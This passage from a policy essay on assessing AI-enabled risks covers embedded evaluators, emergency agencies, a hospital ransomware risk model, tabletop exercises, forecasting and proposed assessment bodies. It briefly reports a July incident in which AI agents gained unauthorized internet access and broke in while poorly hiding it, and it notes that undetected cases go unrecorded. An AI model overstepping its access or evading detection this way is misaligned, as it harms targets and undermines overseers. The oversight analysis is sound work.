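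OpenAI has asked Congress for mandatory national safety requirements and, in the meantime, supports four California bills, including one on independent safety assessments. Its paper *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to document the safety of any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, a kind of trial and error, before continuing it. A regulator could check these documents only if it had the right to see them and enough experts to judge them.

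### Evaluators inside the companies

Outside evaluators have recently gained the kind of access that might have let them catch the problem in May. In October 2026 Anthropic gave six METR staff members access similar to that of its own employees. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* compares them to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and less freedom to publish.

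OpenAI followed in November with agreements covering METR, Transluce, Apollo Research and Goodfire. According to its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, each organization works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for publication to be delayed.

Redactions matter most when the secret information is the most useful, as it was in METR's assessment of AI research at Anthropic. Delays matter more for a warning than for a general study, because a report on an active danger could arrive after the company has replaced the model.

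METR's staff also have less authority than bank examiners, who work for an agency that can fine a bank or restrict its business. They can publish a warning, but they can't stop a training run, and they depend on the company for access. Even legal power doesn't guarantee action. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, it had 31 unresolved warnings from its supervisors, about three times as many as similar banks, and the Federal Reserve later admitted that the supervisors had not acted forcefully enough.

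Embedded evaluators could still have helped in May. OpenAI's team had seen the warning signs, and an outsider whose job was to look for misaligned behavior might have recognized their importance and told senior managers. The evaluator would have needed access to the relevant records and an agreed scope that included internal tests.

### Agencies that would handle an emergency

If an AI incident seriously harmed the public, agencies would have to respond with the staff and plans they already had. The US cybersecurity agency CISA shrank from about 3,400 people to about 2,400 in 2025, so it had fewer staff during the autumn attacks of 2026 than when it wrote many of its plans. In April 2025 the US health department also announced about 2,400 job cuts at the CDC, though it later reversed some of them.

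The United States and Britain have both rehearsed for some emergencies. In June 2024 CISA led the first federal exercise on an AI security incident, with more than 50 specialists from government and industry. Britain held a large pandemic exercise, Pegasus, in autumn 2025, nine years after Exercise Cygnus exposed problems that the government failed to fix. An exercise improves a country's defenses only if officials act on the results, so an assessor should check how many of the recommended fixes they have completed.

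Outsiders know little about the government's part in the July incident. OpenAI's two main public summaries name no government agency among those that found, stopped or investigated it. *Did OpenAI underplay or overstate 'unprecedented cyber incident'?* (Combs, 2026) reports that the FBI declined to comment. Officials may have known early and worked in private. An assessor would need to know when a company first told the government and which official could have ordered it to stop, but neither fact is public.

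### Whether institutions set the pace

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, argue that how quickly AI transforms society will depend more on human and organizational change than on progress in the models. They consider AI transformative and expect it to keep improving fast. But they think many AI executives, and some of the industry's strongest critics, ignore the obstacles between a new ability and its effects, while others recognize the obstacles but treat existing institutions as fixed. For example, AI may speed up drug discovery while clinical trials still take years. Kapoor and colleagues want researchers to ask how trials could become faster.

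They favor many kinds of defense against AI's risks and call resilience the most neglected. They made this argument while announcing a new organization that will research resilience, so they have an interest in the conclusion. But Bengio and colleagues also judged that known spending on resilience was small compared with investment in AI.

The main worry about relying on institutions is that they adapt over years while models change over months. The European Commission proposed its AI law in April 2021 and gained the power to withdraw a general-purpose model more than five years later. A developer that kept to the interval between Claude Mythos Preview and Mythos 5.1 could release about a dozen generations in that time.

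When institutions are slow to adopt AI, some dangers shrink and others grow. A company that takes two years to adopt AI avoids mistakes by its own AI systems during that time, and its employees have longer to adjust. But the delay doesn't stop attackers from using AI against the company, and it keeps the company from using AI to defend itself. The bottlenecks that Kapoor and colleagues describe could therefore slow AI's effects on medicine or employment while making society more vulnerable to cyberattacks.

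Kapoor and Narayanan have accepted part of this criticism. They made the bottleneck argument in 2025 in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*. In September 2026 they wrote that they had been too confident that companies would take basic precautions, and had underestimated how quickly AI could improve in areas such as cybersecurity. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (2026), they also call AI-driven cyberattacks an urgent risk, because agents can carry them out without much human help. They still think companies can keep control of their agents with enough investment, and they want standards for how AI companies organize themselves.

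Kapoor and Narayanan also see the July incident as evidence that warnings will come before disasters. The agents behaved dangerously while they were still far from causing serious harm and bad at hiding what they did, and the public reacted fiercely. Many security specialists blamed poor precautions, and Kapoor and Narayanan agree that known methods would have prevented the break-in. If so, the company could act on the warning without new research.

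The dates partly support them. About 18 weeks passed between the first unauthorized internet access in May and the end of the second pause, slightly less than the time between the two Anthropic models. So a company under strong pressure can change its procedures within about one model generation. But OpenAI missed the first signs, and its first repairs failed. It also only had to change its own internal rules, which is much easier than passing a law or rebuilding a health agency.

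The evidence favors Kapoor and colleagues on effects that depend on organizations adopting AI, and their critics on attacks that don't. Kapoor and colleagues' claim that society has neglected resilience is well supported, though little evidence yet shows which resilience measures work best against AI risks. It is still unclear whether warnings will keep arriving in time. Known incidents are a biased sample because they exclude any in which agents avoided detection. Researchers could make progress by recording, for each new incident, the time from its first sign to a lasting fix. If lasting fixes still took four months when new generations of models were arriving every two months, the case for relying on early warnings would be much weaker.

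## How an assessment could be put together, and who would do it

After measuring attackers' abilities, a society's defenses and how quickly its institutions respond, AI assessors still have to combine the results into an answer that a decision-maker can use. They have no standard format for this yet, but they could base one on military practice and recent work on AI risk.

### The parts of a finished assessment

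An assessment starts with a narrow question that names the attackers, the target and the period. By contrast, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts' views, includes a broad category called "AI possessing dangerous capabilities", which covers weapons, hacking, political persuasion and AI systems that spread themselves, among other things. An estimate for the whole category might help a government rank it against other AI risks, but a hospital manager could do little with it, because the defenses against each of these dangers are different.

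The middle parts of the assessment adapt the military method of studying trends, doctrine, asymmetries and scenarios. For trends, assessors record what models can do, what they cost and how soon open-weight versions appear, since attackers need access as well as ability. Criminals publish no doctrine, so assessors infer from past incidents how many people attack and whom they target. Assessors judge defenses by results from tests, exercises and real emergencies, and rely on written plans only where nothing better exists. They then look for asymmetries and run exercises to see how a scenario might unfold.

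At the end, the assessors state a judgment, their confidence in it, and the signs that would change it. Confidence is different from likelihood. Most people would be very confident that a coin has a 50 percent chance of landing heads, but a 50 percent estimate for a new kind of attack may be little more than a guess.

### A one-page example for regional hospitals

The example below concerns an imaginary region with 12 hospitals. All the figures marked "illustrative" are invented.

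| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Question | How likely is it that, between January 2027 and June 2028, criminals force at least one hospital to turn ambulances away for more than three days? |
| Trends | AI agents raise serious attempts from 10 to 30 per hospital over the period (illustrative). Open models trail the best closed ones by months on cyber tasks. |
| Defenses as observed | One attempt in 200 disrupts care (illustrative). In surprise tests, four of the 12 hospitals restored patient records within three days (illustrative). |
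| Asymmetries | Attackers can retry cheaply. Hospitals can prepare backups and paper procedures that work against any attacker. |
| Scenario for an exercise | A records supplier fails, and five hospitals lose access on the same day. |
| Judgment | About 70 percent, with a range of 55 to 91 percent (illustrative). Low confidence. |
| Signs that would change it | Lower if ten hospitals pass the restoration test. Higher if attempts pass 60 per hospital. |

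The judgment comes from a calculation. Attackers make a total of 360 attempts. One in 200 disrupts care, and two-thirds of those disruptions last more than three days, so each attempt has a one in 300 chance of causing a long closure. The chance of at least one long closure is 1 − (299/300)^360, or about 70 percent. At 10 attempts per hospital, the rate before AI agents, the chance would be 33 percent. The range comes from varying the number of attempts per hospital from 20 to 60.

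If ten hospitals could restore their records in three days, the chance would fall to about 26 percent. That is lower than it was before AI agents, even though attackers try three times as often.

Confidence is low because the estimated number of attempts is close to a guess, as victims rarely report failed ones. The calculation also treats each hospital separately, although a failure at a shared supplier could close several at once and leave their patients with nowhere to go. The exercise would examine that case.

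Replacing the invented figures with real ones would be hard. The South Dakota Healthcare Preparedness Coalition's *2026 Comprehensive Healthcare HVA and Readiness Assessment Report* (2026) covers nearly 40 organizations, including more than 25 hospitals. It found that the organizations have strong written emergency plans and good physical resilience but depend heavily on one another. Written plans don't show how long a hospital takes to restore its records. Federal funding hasn't produced the missing data either. According to Healthcare Purchasing News' *Report Finds Public Health Emergency Readiness Programs Lack Formal Coordination* (2026), the Government Accountability Office (GAO) found that two key readiness programs do not adequately track whether states and localities can respond to emergencies.

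The trade article *Would your hospital survive 48 hours without Epic?* (Digital Health Insights, 2026) puts average hospital downtime after a major IT disruption at more than four weeks. If that is even roughly right, most hospitals would fail a three-day test, and restoration time is probably the most useful number to collect first.

### Numerical risk models

The hospital calculation is a very small risk model. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, built nine larger ones, for attacks ranging from amateurs' scam emails to espionage by states. Each multiplies four factors:

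expected yearly harm = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success.

Murray and colleagues set a baseline from records of attacks in which AI gave little or no help. They then asked cybersecurity experts how each factor would change if attackers had a model that could solve particular tasks from two benchmarks. Nine of the 43 experts they approached took part. For a single scenario, ransomware attacks on small companies, each expert had to make 50 estimates, discuss them with the others and then revise them. Repeating this for every scenario would have taken too long, so the researchers had an AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, simulate five experts and used its estimates for the other eight scenarios. A computer simulation drew values at random from the experts' ranges to produce a spread of possible totals.

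The best AI models of late 2025 raised expected harm in seven of the nine scenarios. Expected harm fell for espionage and for ransomware against large companies, but part of that drop was an artifact of the simulated experts giving narrower ranges than the baseline had. In the scenario that both groups estimated, the human experts expected much larger increases than the simulated experts did, sometimes more than ten times as large. The human experts also made mistakes, including one estimate that was a third of the baseline value, apparently because the expert had overlooked the baseline.

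Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions. For a net assessment, a bigger problem is that their models leave out how defenders would respond. The results are therefore still gross judgments, but the structure has room for more factors. Murray and colleagues suggest adding the chance that attackers get past an AI model's safeguards, and an assessor could also add how quickly victims recover. Because the factors are written down, a reader who disagrees with the result can change one of them and see how much the total moves.

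### What exercises add

A risk model contains only the factors its builders thought of, and an exercise can reveal others. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes three sessions with senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France. In each, 15 to 20 officials played cabinet members during a wave of cyberattacks. Criminals were exploiting FlowGPT, a fictional AI model whose developer the government had publicly funded. In the second turn, a competitor released an equally capable open-weight model with few safeguards, so the government could no longer solve the problem by pressuring one company.

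The officials lost time debating whether the attacks amounted to a national crisis, because they had no agreed threshold for one. Their agencies also had no baseline assessment of how exposed critical systems were, so they couldn't decide what to protect first. They had to rely on the developer's account to judge the model. A net assessment prepared in advance would have supplied much of what they lacked.

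Running one scenario many times can separate a group's quirks from a lasting disagreement. *Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) describes ten runs, with 119 participants, of a biological crisis in which an AI-generated virus escaped by accident. The policies participants recommended depended heavily on whether they thought AI only strengthened existing biological threats or changed them fundamentally. Across the runs, they named better disease surveillance and early warning as the greatest need. Girven, who helps run these exercises at RAND, says their goal is preparedness, not prediction. How often a crisis ends badly in such games is therefore weak evidence of how often it would in reality.

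Most of these exercises give players a fixed crisis, but playing against a thinking opponent can reveal asymmetries that a scripted crisis would not. In *Red Kraken*, a cyber wargame from the Washington think tank CSIS, two teams placed tokens on possible targets, and a team won a target by having three more tokens there than the other. The American team spread its defenses widely. The Chinese team concentrated on West Coast ports and disrupted them for roughly three to five days, while railways and aviation kept running. The scoring rule partly explains this result. With 12 tokens each and four targets, a defender who places three on every target loses any target where the attacker places six. Designers should therefore check whether a result holds under different rules.

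The hospital example could also draw on a real exercise. The Health Sector Coordinating Council's *Operation Vital Signs National Cybersecurity Exercise Summary Recap* (2026) describes a two-day event in July, the first national tabletop exercise designed for American healthcare. An average of more than 500 people discussed how they would handle a failure of shared digital services. Participants gained contacts and a better idea of where to get help, but a discussion cannot measure whether anyone could restore a records system in three days. Separate exercise findings from the threat-sharing group Health-ISAC point to poor coordination between cyber and physical security teams. Someone would have to test that coordination too, because a locked-out badge system can keep technicians away from the machines they need to repair.

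### Forecasts and written judgments

Where data are missing, assessors can ask experts for probabilities, as the Forecasting Research Institute did for epidemics. They can also write out their reasoning and state the conclusion in standard terms for likelihood. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) takes this second approach to whether more wars involving smaller powers would increase the harm expected from catastrophic terrorism. It rates an increase "likely or probable" overall, but only a "realistic possibility", with low confidence, for one route, in which AI helps attackers coordinate.

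British intelligence analysts use the same terms on a fixed scale, where "likely or probable" means 55 to 75 percent and "realistic possibility" means 40 to just under 50 percent. This stops one reader from taking "likely" to mean 51 percent and another 95. But the scale doesn't show the size of the change. A 60 percent chance that risk rises slightly and a 60 percent chance that it rises tenfold would both be labeled "likely", so the hospital judgment also needs its numbers.

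*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) describes a process in which analysts write and refine scenarios of catastrophe, which are then combined with numerical estimates. This is meant to counter the habit of inferring future risks only from past ones. For the hospitals, an exercise might reveal the danger from a shared supplier, forecasters could estimate its likelihood, and the risk model could then include it. Someone would still need to judge which of the resulting numbers deserve trust and explain that judgment in writing.

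### Scoring the assessors

Assessors often make only claims that events couldn't contradict, so they never find out whether they were right. The Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, which Stephen Casper and several co-authors published in October 2026, does better by ending with nine falsifiable predictions about how the first major AI-enabled cyber, biological or chemical terrorist attack may occur. In a pre-mortem, people imagine that a failure has already happened and look for its causes, in this case mistakes by AI developers, distributors and governments.

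After such an attack, anyone could check the nine predictions against it. But the predictions are about how an attack would happen, so they do not test an estimate of how likely one is. An assessor who greatly exaggerated that likelihood would face no penalty as long as no attack came. The check also relies on a single attack, and an unusual one could make a sound analysis look wrong.

Forecasters usually score probabilities with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. If two of ten warnings come true, an accurate assessor who gave each a 20 percent chance scores 0.16, which is better than an alarmist who said 60 percent (0.32) or a complacent assessor who said 2 percent (0.19).

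The score helps little with very rare disasters. The chance of ten years without a disaster is 97 percent if the yearly risk is 0.3 percent, and still 74 percent if the risk is 3 percent. Such a decade would therefore give little evidence about which of two assessors was right, even if their estimates differed tenfold. Assessors should also predict smaller things they can check within months, such as how many hospitals will pass a restoration test, or when an open-weight model will complete a particular cyber range.

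### Proposals for an assessment body

Three proposals describe very different organizations for doing this work. In *Mind the Gap* (2024), Chilukuri, of the think tank CNAS, argued for an Office of Technology Net Assessment, which a bipartisan group of senators had proposed. Chilukuri blamed Washington's short attention span for the fall in America's share of world chip manufacturing from 37 percent in 1990 to 12 percent. The office would combine data on American laboratories, workers and supply chains with classified information about rivals. The Senate Intelligence Committee approved the idea unanimously in 2023, but Congress had not passed it by February 2024.

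*Defense Against the AI Dark Arts* (Zelikow, Cuéllar and colleagues, 2024) proposes an allied enterprise to work out what the worst people in the world could do with the most advanced models. Its evaluators would study companies' products and the weapons that enemies might build with their own models, then guide work on countermeasures and preparedness. The plan builds on the British and American testing institutes and keeps the evaluators separate from regulators. Zelikow and his co-authors, who include Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Jason Matheny of RAND, want elected governments to weigh risks against benefits, with the evaluators only informing them. Marshall similarly separated diagnosis from prescription.

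*After Mythos*, a 2026 memo by Rosen and Covino for the think tank IAPS, proposed an information center instead. The office that oversees American intelligence agencies would collect classified warnings, while CAISI, the American testing institute, would contribute test results and reports from industry. Together they would track signs that models were approaching dangerous levels of capability and tie each sign to a planned response, such as tighter export controls or more money for automated defense. The center would also pass warnings to CISA and companies.

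No government appears to have adopted any of these proposals in full, but parts of them exist. When Zelikow and colleagues wrote, the British and American institutes had already agreed to cooperate and had begun testing models before release. Rosen and Covino want CAISI to have a legal mandate and at least $84 million a year, more than eight times its 2024 funding limit. They add that CAISI's agreements seem to cover only models that companies plan to release, which leaves the same gap as in the Hugging Face case.

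None of the three bodies could complete the hospital page alone. Chilukuri's office would compare countries, so it might find that China leads in some technology without learning whether a hospital can survive a week offline. The other two could supply model trends and warnings about attackers. Rosen and Covino's plan for AI-assisted intrusion tests comes closest to measuring defenses, but it would test federal networks. A practical start would be to attach a restoration test to the preparedness money the health department already distributes, which would also address GAO's complaint about poor tracking.

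### Secrecy, access and motives

A public list of weak hospitals would help attackers, but outsiders can't correct a secret one, as the Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment showed. Publishing the list does more harm when the weakness is rare. If eight of 12 hospitals are weak, an attacker choosing at random has a two-thirds chance of picking a weak one, so the list adds little. If only one is weak, the list makes the attacker 12 times as likely to pick it. Secrecy is also less useful if AI agents can easily check all 12.

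Assessors could publish their methods and regional totals, and give results that name individual organizations only to the hospitals and officials who can act on them. Zelikow and colleagues suggest a similar arrangement between countries, with a small group for the most sensitive work and larger groups for shared guidance and standards. The officials in Shamir and colleagues' exercises found specific advice to the most exposed organizations more useful than broad warnings or silence. Reviewers with security clearances could check the results kept secret, though the public would still have to trust whoever chose the reviewers.

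Developers hold most of the data about models and may not want to share it with rivals or regulators. The Federation of American Scientists' *An Early Warning System for AI-Powered Threats to National Security* recommends that Congress require developers of advanced models to report results about dangerous abilities. To make this easier to accept, the plan would shield trade secrets from public records requests and protect employees who report problems. The paper estimates that an office handling 100 to 1,000 reports a year would need $8 million. The plan relied partly on reporting rules in an executive order that President Trump revoked in January 2025.

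Rosen and Covino prefer to negotiate access to internal models. This could start sooner than a new law, but the companies that agree may be the ones with the least to hide. Shamir and colleagues suggest that governments use public funding and contracts as leverage, which would work best on developers that need the money. Zelikow and colleagues propose keeping evaluators apart from regulators, which should make companies more open but could also leave evaluators who find a danger without the power to stop it.

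Assessors may also have reasons to exaggerate. An article in CTC Sentinel (2026), a counterterrorism journal published at West Point, argues that many expected uses of AI by terrorists come from speculative worst cases, and that terrorists have historically preferred cheap, reliable tools. Lawson (2026), in *The 9/11 Lesson for AI?*, accuses current and former officials of using the anniversary of the attacks to promote AI doom. He thinks similar fears about technology in the late 1990s helped distract the United States from the growing threat of Islamic extremism. The 9/11 Commission, which Zelikow directed, drew nearly the opposite lesson and blamed a failure of imagination. An assessor can address both concerns by considering a wide range of scenarios and giving each a probability that can be scored against what happens.

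Governments can have reasons to play down a threat. In Shamir and colleagues' exercises, acting against FlowGPT's developer meant admitting that the state had backed the wrong company. An assessment office reporting to the ministry that chose the company would face the same pressure to play down the threat, so its budget and leadership should come from outside that ministry.

In *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, Carpenter (2026) proposes that insurers price the most severe AI risks, as the American government has for years required them to do for hypothetical terrorist attacks. Insurers have a financial reason to price accurately, since they can lose money if their prices are too low and customers if they are too high. That incentive is weaker when nobody buys the policy, and insurers have no record of AI catastrophes to work from. Their estimates would still be a useful check on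 those of developers and officials, who have different interests.

Competing assessments can fail too. In 1976 the CIA let a team of outside critics write a rival estimate of Soviet forces. The organizers had chosen people who already believed the official estimates understated the threat, and many of the team's alarming claims later proved exaggerated. A second team of AI assessors would be more useful if its members held varied views and both teams had to make predictions that others could score.
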